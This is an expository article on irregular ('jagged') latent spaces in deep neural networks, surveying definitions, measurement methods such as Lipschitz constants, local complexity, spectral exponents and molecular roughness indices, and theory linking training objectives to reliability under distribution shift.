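# Jagged latent spaces in deep networks and their effect on reliability under distribution shift

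## What a latent space is and what makes one jagged

A deep neural network is a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with a large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the training loss, which is the network's error on a set of example inputs. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, recombines them and passes on a new list. The last layer's list is the network's answer. The lists in between are its internal description of the input, and each one is a point in a space called a latent space.

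Networks often do well on new inputs that resemble their training data and badly on inputs that do not. A difference between the training inputs and those encountered in use is called a distribution shift. One suspected cause of the bad results is a disordered latent space, which is the network's internal description of its inputs. The network may have fitted its training data using a description that is rough, misshapen or broken into pieces, and the defect may stay harmless until an unusual input arrives. This is hard to test, partly because researchers use "smooth", "irregular" and "jagged" for different properties.

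### Layers, activations and latent space

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so a network receives it as 784 numbers. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, trained networks whose layers reduce those 784 numbers to 128, then 64, then 32, then as few as 2. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. They change with the input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. If we treat the 32 activations of one layer as coordinates, each image is a point in a 32-dimensional space, and 60,000 images form a cloud of points.

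In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of "latent space". In the narrow sense, it is the space at the bottleneck of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through one narrow layer and then reconstructs it. In the broad sense, it is the space of activations at any layer. Studies of reliability mostly need the broad sense because they examine image classifiers and language models, which usually have no such bottleneck. In this sense, each layer has its own latent space, and a finding about one layer may not hold at the next.

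### Where irregularity can sit

The chosen layer splits a network into two parts. The front part, the encoder h, maps an input x to a latent point z = h(x), and the back part, the readout r, maps z to an output r(z). The encoder, the set of latent points and the readout can each be irregular. Published claims about "smooth latent spaces" concern all three.

For the encoder, *Latent Diffusion Pretraining for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) reports that adding noise to a crystal's description moves its latent point by an amount roughly proportional to the noise. Two other papers deal with the readout. *Smooth Diffusion* (2023) pushes an image generator during training towards changing the picture by a fixed amount for every fixed-size step in the latent noise. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) adds random noise to latent points during training and requires the decoder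 to recover the original text.

In *Latent Space Characterization of Autoencoder Variants*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2024) use "latent space" to mean the set of latent points. They rearranged the activations for each MNIST image into three matrices and computed each matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it contains. In a convolutional autoencoder and a denoising one (trained to clean up noisy images), the rank of the largest matrix varied from 29 to 48 across clean images. The latent points therefore lie on a patchwork of surfaces with different dimensions. In a variational autoencoder, which encodes an input as a probability distribution instead of a single point, the same rank was 48 for every image, and they call this latent space smooth.

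Smoothness can also be defined relative to a chosen property of the data. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) compares the difference in the amount of ink between digits that are neighbours in latent space with the difference between digits picked at random. A small ratio of the first to the second counts as smooth. By this measure, a latent space could be smooth for ink and rough for another property, so a claim of smoothness needs to specify what is smooth and sometimes for which property.

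### Roughness, irregular shape and fracture

"Jagged latent space" has no agreed definition. A representation is the way a network encodes inputs and concepts in its activations, and "jagged representation" is a convenient umbrella term for three properties that no one has shown to occur together.

Roughness means that small changes in the input cause large changes in the latent point. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) estimates it by moving a molecule's atoms very slightly and recording the largest ratio of latent movement to atomic movement, which approximates the Lipschitz constant. Roughness is a concern when irrelevant changes to the input move the latent point far. Less roughness is not automatically better, because some small changes matter, such as the few pixels that turn a 9 into a 4, and these should move the point considerably. An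 encoder that sends every input to the same point is perfectly smooth but useless.

A latent space can be jagged because its set of latent points has an irregular shape. Many researchers assume that these points lie on or near a manifold, a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension when seen close up, as the surface of a ball does. A set can fail to be a manifold by coming to a sharp tip (a cusp), narrowing to a single point between two thicker parts (a pinch point), or changing dimension from place to place. It may also have gaps, which do not by themselves stop it from being a manifold but leave regions that no training input reached. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) found apparent cusps and pinch points among the token embeddings of the language model Mistral 7B, which are the latent points that its first layer assigns to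 words and fragments of words. They use "irregularity" to mean either a true failure of this kind or very strong curvature.

Fracture and entanglement describe how a network represents concepts. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a representation fractured when the network implements one concept in several disconnected copies, such as one way of adding for calculus problems and another for physics. They call it entangled when concepts that should be independent interfere with each other, as when the units that change hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage in the background. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, which encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations.

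Over-compression is a different defect, almost the opposite of roughness. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, studied the second-to-last layer of image classifiers, where each class forms its own cloud of points and a linear readout makes the decision. Networks whose clouds had fewer effective dimensions did worse when the task moved to classes they had never seen, even when accuracy on the original classes was nearly the same. Their latent spaces had lost distinctions that the original task did not need. A failure under shift therefore does not prove that a latent space is jagged in any sense, and smoothing and compacting a representation could in principle make over-compression worse.

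### Two functions with the same training loss

Suppose a network has to learn from eleven examples, x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 10, with x itself as the target. Two functions it might end up with are

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = x + 0.8 sin(2πx).

The sine is zero at every whole number, so both functions fit the data perfectly. They differ between the whole numbers, for example at x = 2.25, where the sine equals 1 and g returns 3.05, which is wrong by 0.8. The slope of f is 1 everywhere, while the slope of g is 1 + 1.6π cos(2πx), which peaks at about 6 exactly at the training points. Both functions have the same training loss, so if training arrives at f, the reason must be something else, such as the architecture, the starting weights, the path gradient descent takes, or an added penalty on steep functions.

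Whether a test reveals the fault in g depends on which inputs it includes. The function g is exactly right at x = 11, 12 and 13, which are outside the training range, and also at 2.5. It is wrong at inputs like 2.25, which are well inside the range.

The example also shows that the encoder, the readout and the network as a whole need not all be jagged together. Let h(x) = x + 0.8 sin(2πx) and r(z) = z, so that the encoder is rough and the readout is smooth. If the two functions are swapped, the latent space has no fault and the readout is rough, but the network still computes g. If the encoder instead records both x and 0.8 sin(2πx), and the readout ignores the second number, the encoder is rough but every answer is correct. In all these cases the inputs from 0 to 10 form an unbroken line or a smooth curve in latent space, so a test of its shape would not detect the roughness. Fracture would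 also go undetected. A network could compute f with one group of units for x below 5 and an unconnected group for x above 5, and the problem would appear only if someone retrained it on a few low inputs to return x + 1 and expected its outputs for high inputs to change too.

Bad points are harder to find in many dimensions than one-dimensional toy examples suggest. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on deliberately altered inputs, describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors in 10 million samples. But its boundary was an ellipsoid, most of whose axes were too short or too long to stay between the spheres. The network therefore misclassifies some points on the spheres, though random sampling almost never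 finds them.

Farther from the data, training constrains the function even less. When Agarwala and colleagues fed images of random pixels to autoencoders trained on digits, the rebuilt images varied with the size of the latent space and with the random seed that set the starting weights. This is good evidence that training constrains the function only loosely there. But such images have no correct output, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak constraint causes mistakes on inputs people care about.

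### Kinds of distribution shift

"Out of distribution" is a vague description unless we specify how the new inputs differ from the training data. Corruption, where noise, blur or a bad sensor damages the input but leaves its label unchanged, looks like the mildest case. *NEO* (2025) finds that corruption changes a few latent dimensions much more than the rest, and that much of the change is a displacement common to all the points. Re-centring the corrupted points to undo this displacement brings them closer in direction to their clean counterparts. Such a displacement can reduce accuracy even when the latent space isn't jagged.

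A network's existing outputs don't cover new classes, so researchers usually freeze the network and fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its activations for those classes. The probe's accuracy depends on whether the representation kept the distinctions that the new task needs, so over-compression is a plausible cause of poor results.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for incidental reasons. A network may learn to recognise boats by the water around them and then miss a boat in a shed. Even a perfectly smooth network can make this mistake, because it comes from learning the wrong cue. New combinations of familiar parts pose a different problem. For example, a network trained on red squares, red circles and blue circles may be tested on a blue square. If colour and shape each have one reusable encoding, the blue square should cause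 little difficulty. If the network has a separate encoding for each pair, or if its colour units disturb its shape units, it has no suitable encoding ready for the blue square. The argument from fracture and entanglement therefore applies most directly to new combinations.

Finally, worst-case perturbations are small changes chosen to cause an error, and an input altered this way is called an adversarial example. An attacker can find these changes with the same calculus used to train a network, by computing how the loss changes with each pixel and then moving every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Adversarial examples seem connected to roughness because a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output, but *Ironing Out the Squiggles* sets out competing explanations. One is that the learned function has accidental quirks. Another, due to Andrew Ilyas and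 colleagues, is that networks pick up patterns that really do predict the label but that humans do not notice. In that case, the function's steepness towards those patterns is not accidental. As evidence, they showed that a model trained only on adversarial examples, with labels that look wrong to people, did well on ordinary images.

### Jagged intelligence is something else

"Jagged intelligence" means uneven ability across tasks. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The unevenness has changed as models have improved. In February 2026, an AAP press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), still reported that leading systems failed at some seemingly simple tasks. By November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that simple errors were no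 longer the main gap in Anthropic's newest model. He asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not notice that the joy was missing.

All of this is about outputs. Patchy training data can also make outputs uneven, so unevenness does not prove that the latent space is irregular. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to randomly scrambled 15-puzzles, the sliding-tile game. It solved 99.9% of new random boards but failed on a board one move from completion, and it gave its initial wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Bhatia attributes this to the training data, which contained hardly any easy boards because only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution.

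In Gans's model, reliability is jagged even though no representation is faulty. The correct answers follow a rough random path across a line of tasks. The system knows the answer at scattered points and draws a straight line between each neighboring pair, which is the best possible guess. Its expected squared error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap. Performance is therefore uneven, as in the sine example, although there the learned function wiggled and the truth was straight.

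Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, argue that jaggedness arises because training spreads a limited budget of weight updates unevenly over different capabilities, with coupling between representations as only one factor. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes it instead to the sim-to-real gap, roboticists' term for the difference between a practice environment and the real one.

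Still, uneven ability can have internal causes. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked for them in recurrent networks of about 40,000 weights. These networks read a series of boards, each with amounts placed in five slots, and predict what kind of board comes next. The right prediction depends only on the total in slot 1 and on an on/off state carried over from earlier boards. After training, a linear probe could read the slot-1 total from the activations on 97–98% of boards, but the other totals on only 5–10%. The probe measures how readable a quantity is, not the roughness or shape of the latent space. The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25.

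In a later version of the experiment, nearly all the boards that the networks misread had slot-1 totals at or near the cutoffs between categories. Feeding the network's own learned totals directly into its prediction cut such misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. This is decent causal evidence that both the internal quantity and the network's access to it mattered. However, some networks that received the exact totals still failed the reliability criteria. Of the 42 sequences with sizeable errors that Tsiokos diagnosed, 20 coincided with a misread board, 3 coincided with a fault in carrying the state forward, and 19 remained unexplained.

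## How irregularity in a representation is measured

Researchers also measure the latent space itself, because a network's uneven answers do not show whether the space is rough, misshapen or fractured. Each measure responds to only some defects. Several also change when the latent space is rescaled, even though rescaling does not change the network's answers.

### Slopes: the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

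Roughness is about slope. For an encoder h with many inputs and many latent coordinates, the slope at an input x is a whole table of numbers, the Jacobian matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which latent coordinate i changes as input number j changes. The largest singular value of this matrix is the greatest factor by which the encoder stretches a very small step away from x. The Lipschitz constant extends this to steps of any size. It is the smallest number L for which

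‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y.

Nobody can check every pair, so people compute bounds on the Lipschitz constant. The largest ratio in a sample of pairs is a lower bound, but it may be far too low. The earlier example g(x) = x + 0.8 sin(2πx) has a Lipschitz constant of about 6, but every pair of its training points gives a ratio of exactly 1. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper bound, which is often far too high because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer does.

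The constant also describes only the place where the function is steepest. A function with one steep step far from any data can have the same constant as a function that is steep everywhere. Language models may have no finite constant, because self-attention, the operation they use to combine information from different words, is not Lipschitz in general. Any constant reported for such a model therefore holds only over a limited range of inputs.

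A more basic difficulty is that the Lipschitz constant depends on scale. A classifier usually computes a score for each class and picks the highest. If we multiply all the scores by 10, the Lipschitz constant becomes ten times larger but every prediction stays the same. For this reason, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, reject the constant as a guide to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Likewise, doubling every latent coordinate and halving the weights applied to them doubles the encoder's Lipschitz constant without changing the network's output. So a raw constant cannot show that one network's latent space is rougher than another's. The constant has to be measured relative to something, such as the typical distance between two latent points.

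Von Berg and colleagues instead use distance in input space. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, and class stability is the average margin over the data. Rescaling the scores does not affect it. Their other measure, normalized co-stability, combines the lead of the winning score with the regularity of the score function, which limits how quickly that lead can shrink. For example, if the winning score leads by 3 and the lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, then no input within a distance of 1.5 gets a different prediction. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes 3 and 2 to 30 and 20, but the safe distance is still 1.5.

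On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures rose with network width and test accuracy, while traditional measures based on weight size were largely uninformative. But the test images came from the training distribution, and the theory gives no explicit bound on errors under distribution shift. Class stability also describes the network as a whole, so a low value does not show whether the problem is in the encoder or the readout.

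### Local complexity

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides input space into many linear regions. It is exactly linear within each region, and its slope can change only at the boundaries, where some unit switches on or off. A ReLU network that approximated g would need many boundaries between 0 and 10, whereas one that computed f(x) = x would need none.

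Counting regions exactly is hard, and a small change in the weights can alter the count. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, therefore measure the average density of the boundaries between regions. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every unit's bias, which sets where the unit switches. They then compute the expected area of boundary inside a small ball around an input x and divide it by the ball's volume. As the ball shrinks, this ratio approaches a density f(x), and the local complexity LC is the average of f(x) over the data. When the input is a single number, f(x) is the expected number of boundaries per unit of length around x.

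They prove that this average is approximately a sum over the network's units:

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1ᵢ(x) ]

Here zᵢ(x) is the signal arriving at unit i, which switches on when the signal exceeds its bias. The factor ρᵢ is the bell curve of the noisy bias, and it is high when the unit is close to switching. The gradient norm ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ converts a density on the scale of the signal into a density in input space. The last factor is 1 if a chain of active units connects unit i to the output and 0 if not. For a single unit connected to the output, with z(x) = x and a bias of 0 with noise σ = 0.1, the boundary density is about 4.0 at x = 0, about 2.4 at x = 0.1 and practically zero at x = 0.5. For a real network, computing the sum requires only gradients at a sample of inputs, which is much easier than counting regions.

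The main theorem about reliability concerns total variation, which here means the average steepness of the network's output over the data, TV = E‖∇N(x)‖. Let K be the number of layers and c a constant that depends on the noise. Let C be the largest Lipschitz constant of any "rest of the network", the part that follows a given layer. Rearranged, the theorem reads

TV ≤ (C / Kc) · (LC + correction terms).

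If a network has few boundaries near its data and its later layers are not steep, its output is fairly flat there on average. Flatness matters for adversarial examples because the usual attacks follow the gradient. For networks that take a single number as input, Patel and Montúfar prove that a small enough total variation rules out adversarial examples within a given distance of a confidently classified point. When they trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits, local complexity and total variation both dropped late in training, and robustness to adversarial examples rose.

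The bound is looser than it may seem. C can grow while local complexity falls, and in some of the reported runs the two quantities were related in a more complicated way. Local complexity also does not measure steepness. A network that computes 100x, with all its switching points far from the data, has a local complexity near zero and a slope of 100 everywhere, so the inequality holds only because of the correction terms. Conversely, a network can have many boundaries at which its slope hardly changes.

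This measure also depends on the scale of the weights, though less strongly. In the one-unit example, multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged and its boundary at 0, but the same noise now moves the boundary only a tenth as far. The density at x = 0 rises from 4 to 40, and the density at x = 0.1 falls to almost zero. The average density over evenly spread inputs is nearly the same for both versions.

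Patel and Montúfar also bound local complexity from above using the smallest weight norm with which a network can compute the same function, raised to the power of the number of layers. This gives some reason to expect weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, to lower local complexity.

### The spectral criterion

Another approach needs only the activations, recorded for many inputs. It finds the direction in latent space along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ ..., form a spectrum. They often fall roughly as a power law, with λₙ proportional to n^(−α), where a larger exponent α means a faster fall.

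Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing images. They found that the ranked variances of the neural code fell as n^(−α), with α close to 1 for natural images. They also proved a theorem, which *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) summarises. If the inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold and the number of neurons grows without limit, the code can be continuous and differentiable only if its ranked variances fall faster than n^(−(1 + 2/d)). The threshold exponent is 1.5 for d = 4 and 1.02 for d = 100.

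A simple case shows where the condition α > 1 + 2/d comes from. Suppose the input is an angle and the code consists of waves of increasing frequency, with the variance of the n-th wave proportional to n^(−α). A wave's slope is proportional to its frequency, so its squared slope is proportional to its variance times its frequency squared. With one input dimension, the n-th wave's frequency is proportional to n, so the total squared slope is proportional to the sum of n² · n^(−α), which is finite only if α > 3. With d input dimensions, the number of waves up to frequency k grows as k^d, so the n-th wave's frequency grows only as n^(1/d). The total is then proportional to the sum of n^(2/d − α), which is finite only if α > 1 + 2/d.

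A slowly falling variance spectrum rules out a smooth code in the limit of many neurons, but a fast fall does not prove that the code is smooth. For example, a latent space with a single unit that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along the input range has a discontinuous code. Its spectrum still falls as fast as possible because it has only one positive variance. A finite ReLU network is continuous whatever its spectrum's exponent, so in real networks a slow fall suggests steep slopes rather than breaks.

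Applying the criterion also requires d, which researchers seldom know. An exponent of 1.2 meets it at d = 100 but not at d = 4. Nassar and colleagues, who trained networks with a penalty that pushed their spectra towards 1/n, assumed that d for MNIST was large enough to put the threshold near 1. The result also depends on sample size, because the tail of the spectrum is missing when there are few inputs. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that the mouse responses had about 30 linear dimensions when the animals saw 32 images and about 1,000 when they saw 2,800. The evidence from monkeys is similarly limited, since *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent near 1 from only 166 neurons.

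Layers of the same network can fall on different sides of the threshold. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, fitted exponents to an image autoencoder and found values just above 1 in the early layers, below 1 in the middle layers and above 1 in the last layers. The spectrum in the last layers deviated from a power law, so a single exponent describes it poorly. In a language model, the exponent stayed below 1 throughout. An exponent below 1 fails the criterion for every d, because 1 + 2/d is always more than 1.

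However, a code that fails can still be useful. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2024), in *Energy-information trade-off makes the cortical critical power law the optimal coding*, studied the wave code with two sources of noise, σ₁ in the input and σ₀ in each neuron. They calculated its Fisher information, which sets the best precision that an unbiased decoder can reach when it estimates the input from the noisy activity. For a one-dimensional input and very many neurons, the result is

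I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁² S), where S = 1 + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + ...

S is the sum of squared slopes described earlier. When α is 3 or less, S is infinite and the information equals its maximum, 1/σ₁², however noisy the individual neurons are. With α = 4 and equal noise from both sources, S is about 1.64 and the information is 62% of the maximum, so the smooth code carries less information than the rough one. The rough code still contains the low-frequency waves, and a suitable decoder relies on them. Tatsukawa and Teramae built a maximum-likelihood decoder whose errors matched the formula. They suggest that brains operate at the threshold of α = 3 because a rougher code would use more energy without carrying more information.

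The theory assumes small noise and an optimal decoder. A trained readout may not be optimal, and it may rely on fine detail that happened to help on the training data. In that case, the roughness could still do harm.

### Reach and local dimension

Reach is one measure of the shape of the set of latent points, which the encoder's slope does little to describe. The reach of a set is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the set has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 2 has a reach of 2, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Two parallel sheets that are 0.2 apart have a reach of 0.1. A set that has a sharp corner or a curve that crosses itself has a reach of zero. A small reach therefore means that the set bends tightly somewhere or that two parts of it nearly touch. If two parts nearly touch, a small displacement can move a latent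 point from one to the other.

Reach is hard to estimate from data. Any finite set of points has a reach equal to half the smallest distance between two of them, whatever surface they came from, so an estimate needs assumptions about the surface's shape between the points. Reach also does not detect a rough encoder such as g, whose latent points form a straight segment with infinite reach.

Local dimension is the number of independent directions in which the set extends near a given point. Patel and Montúfar measure it from the encoder as local rank, the average rank of a layer's Jacobian. In practice, they count the singular values above a small cutoff. They prove that local complexity is at most a constant times the sum, over layers, of the square root of the local rank. Networks that keep only a few directions should therefore have fewer boundaries near the data, provided their gradients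 stay bounded. In an experiment with artificial Gaussian data, local complexity and local rank both fell sharply late in training, although local rank behaved less simply on other datasets.

Other estimates use only the latent points. Local principal component analysis takes the neighbours of a point and counts the directions in which they vary appreciably. TwoNN uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the number of dimensions, d, increases. For evenly spread points, the median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. *The topology of molecular representations and its influence on machine learning performance* (Rottach, Schieferdecker and Eickhoff, 2025) applied TwoNN to molecules.

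TwoNN gives one dimension estimate for the whole set, so it would hide a mix of surfaces with different dimensions, like the one Shrivastava and colleagues found in convolutional autoencoders. Estimating the dimension at each point can reveal the mix, but the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For example, a long strip of paper looks one-dimensional in a large neighbourhood and two-dimensional in a smaller one, and with added noise it can look three-dimensional in the smallest.

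Persistent homology detects gaps and loops in a representation. It connects all pairs of points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when separate clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. According to *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026), the method does not account for how strong each connection is and often misses finer geometric differences.

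### Roughness relative to a label

Chemists have done the most to measure roughness relative to a chosen property, or label, because two nearly identical molecules sometimes differ greatly in potency. They call such a pair an activity cliff. They represent molecules as fingerprints (lists of zeros and ones that mark which fragments are present), as descriptors such as weight and number of rings, or as points in the latent space of a pretrained network.

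The simplest measure, SALI, is the difference between two molecules' labels divided by the distance between their representations. Aldeghi, Graff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Roughness of Molecular Property Landscapes and Its Impact on Modellability* that the largest SALI value in a dataset is the observed Lipschitz constant of the map from representation to label.

Measured irregularity depends heavily on the representation. In *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026) counted pairs of molecules that were at least 90% similar but differed more than tenfold in how strongly they bound to a coronavirus protein. For the same 1,924 molecules and the same binding measurements, the count ranged from 142 to 7,903 depending on the representation and the similarity formula. Part of that range probably arises because the 90% threshold is stricter under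 some formulas than others.

Aldeghi and colleagues proposed the roughness index, ROGI, to summarise a whole dataset. It merges molecules into clusters whose members are at most a distance t apart, replaces each label with its cluster's average and computes the standard deviation σₜ of the new labels. As t grows from 0 to 1, the clusters merge and σₜ falls to zero. If neighbours have different labels, averaging wipes out the differences early. With distances and labels scaled to run from 0 to 1, the index is

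ROGI = ∫₀¹ 2(σ₀ − σₜ) dt.

Four points at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 form two pairs at t = 0.1, and the pairs merge only at t = 1. If the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, averaging within the pairs changes nothing, so the index is 0. If the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, both pairs average 0.5, so the spread vanishes at t = 0.1 and the index is 0.9.

Across 55 prediction tasks, the index was usually higher when models trained on the data had larger errors. In two of the three groups of tasks, most correlations were around 0.8 or higher. In the third, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 when fingerprints represented the molecules, perhaps because its tasks were similar in difficulty. The index can also be misleading when all molecules are equally far from one another, because it is then zero due to a lack of information about neighbours rather than a smooth landscape.

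Distances between random points become more alike as dimensions are added, and this distorts ROGI. Graff, Pyzer-Knapp and colleagues (2023) showed in *Evaluating the roughness of structure-property relationships using pretrained molecular representations* that random labels on random points get a lower ROGI in more dimensions, even though the labels are just as random. Their revised index, ROGI-XD, replaces the distance t with the progress of the merging, 1 − log(number of clusters) / log(number of molecules). Across representations on the same task, ROGI-XD had a median correlation with prediction error of between 0.72 and 0.88, depending on the type of model, compared with −0.32 to 0.28 for the original index. By ROGI-XD, frozen pretrained networks gave no smoother landscapes than fingerprints or descriptors.

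Rottach and colleagues found a much weaker correlation between ROGI-XD and relative error, 0.28 over 12 datasets and 25 representations. Their own method, TopoLearn, which predicts the error from persistent homology, reached 0.62. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Graff and colleagues included random embeddings. Rottach and colleagues tried a similar baseline but discarded it because it strongly influenced the correlations. An index may separate useful representations from a useless one and still rank the useful ones poorly.

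Most of these tests used random splits, so the test molecules resembled the training molecules. *Multi-channel learning for integrating structural hierarchies into context-dependent molecular representation* (2023) cautions that a smoother landscape may not improve results when the split introduces a shift, because the index covers the whole dataset. Blake, Deane and Imrie (2026) provide a little evidence on shift in *On the limitations of molecular representations*. They kept molecules with the same core structure together when splitting the data, so the models were tested on unfamiliar cores. A standard set of descriptors gave the lowest ROGI-XD for three of four drug properties, and also a lower median error for those three. This is consistent with roughness mattering under this kind of shift, but four properties are too few to settle the question.

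### The measures side by side

None of these measures detects fracture, because a fractured network can still have gentle slopes, few boundaries and a smooth set of latent points.

In the table, distances between latent points are straight-line distances, and rescaling means multiplying every latent coordinate by the same number. The next layer is assumed to undo any rotation or rescaling, so the network's outputs stay the same. Stretching only some coordinates can change most of the distance-based measures, even though the next layer could undo that too.

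| Measure | What it detects | Changed by rotation? | Changed by rescaling? | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the encoder | Steepest change in the latent point | No | Yes, in proportion | No |
| Class stability | Average distance from inputs to the decision boundary | No | No | No |
| Local complexity | Density of boundaries between linear regions near the data | No | It can be, because the bias noise has a fixed size | No |
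| Total variation | Average steepness of the network's output near the data | No | No | No |
| Spectral exponent | Variance spread over too many directions for a smooth code | No | No | No |
| Reach | Corners, tight bends and parts of the set that nearly touch | No | Yes, in proportion | No |
| Local dimension | Number of independent directions near a point | No | Not if it comes from neighbour distances; local rank with a fixed cutoff can change | No |
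| Persistent homology | Gaps and loops | No | Yes, the distances at which they appear and vanish | No |
| Largest SALI value | Steepest change in a label between two points | No | Yes, in inverse proportion | Yes |
| ROGI and ROGI-XD | Neighbouring points with different labels, over the whole dataset | No | No | Yes |

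## Theory: why training objectives can leave representations irregular

As the sine example showed, a training loss does not determine a network's outputs between the training inputs. It also does not specify the activations that produce the outputs, so many latent spaces give the same loss, and other factors determine which one the network learns.

### Many latent spaces for the same loss

A network with two linear layers is simple enough to analyse exactly. It maps an input x to a latent point h = W₁x and then to an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but moves every latent point from h to Qh. Q can stretch the latent space a thousandfold in one direction and squash it in another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for all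 pairs of weight matrices that minimise the squared error, and found that the latent points can take almost any arrangement that keeps the information the task needs. For a task about positions in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' latent points in the shape of an elephant while keeping the training error at its minimum.

The loss also leaves some outputs undetermined. Suppose the second number of every training input is zero. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so the weights on the second number get no gradient and keep their random starting values. If the network later receives an input with a non-zero second number, those random values affect its output.

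A preference for small weights removes much of this freedom. For example, a network computing y = x with one hidden unit can multiply by 50 and then by 0.02, or by 1 twice. The sum of squared weights is about 2,500 in the first case and 2 in the second, so weight decay favours the second. Braun and colleagues proved that when the total squared weight is as small as possible, the training data determine the arrangement of latent points up to a rotation or reflection. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights must also have representations tied to the task. But a network can tolerate noisy inputs and have low test error with an arbitrary latent space.

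Their simulations found similar behaviour in nonlinear networks. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example in which two networks learned the same elliptical boundary with about 99% accuracy, but their hidden units divide the input space along clearly different lines.

An arbitrary arrangement of latent points need not cause errors, because the readout can undo it. The arrangement matters more when something else uses the points, such as a linear probe or a new final layer. Roughness in the network's whole function can cause errors more directly, and fitting the training data can force the function to be rough too.

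### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the steepness of any function that fits noisy labels. Suppose there are n training inputs of d numbers each, scaled to a typical length of about 1, and the network has p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the variance in the labels that the inputs cannot explain. If the average squared training error is σ² − ε, the network has fitted part of the noise. With high probability its Lipschitz constant L then satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

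L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each. Without the factor ε/σ, the bound is √784 = 28 for a network with one parameter per image (p = n). It falls to about 9 with 600,000 parameters and reaches 1 only at p = nd, about 47 million. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as the roughly n needed just to fit them.

The proof relies on isoperimetry. A distribution has this property if functions that change slowly are nearly constant over most of the inputs. The probability that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by t or more must be at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the function differs from its average by more than 0.2 on fewer than one input in a million, so it cannot return −1 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. At L = 28, the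 bound no longer rules out deviations of size 1.

The probability that one fixed function fits n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters of limited size can compute roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms, so the probability that any of them fits the labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This probability is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

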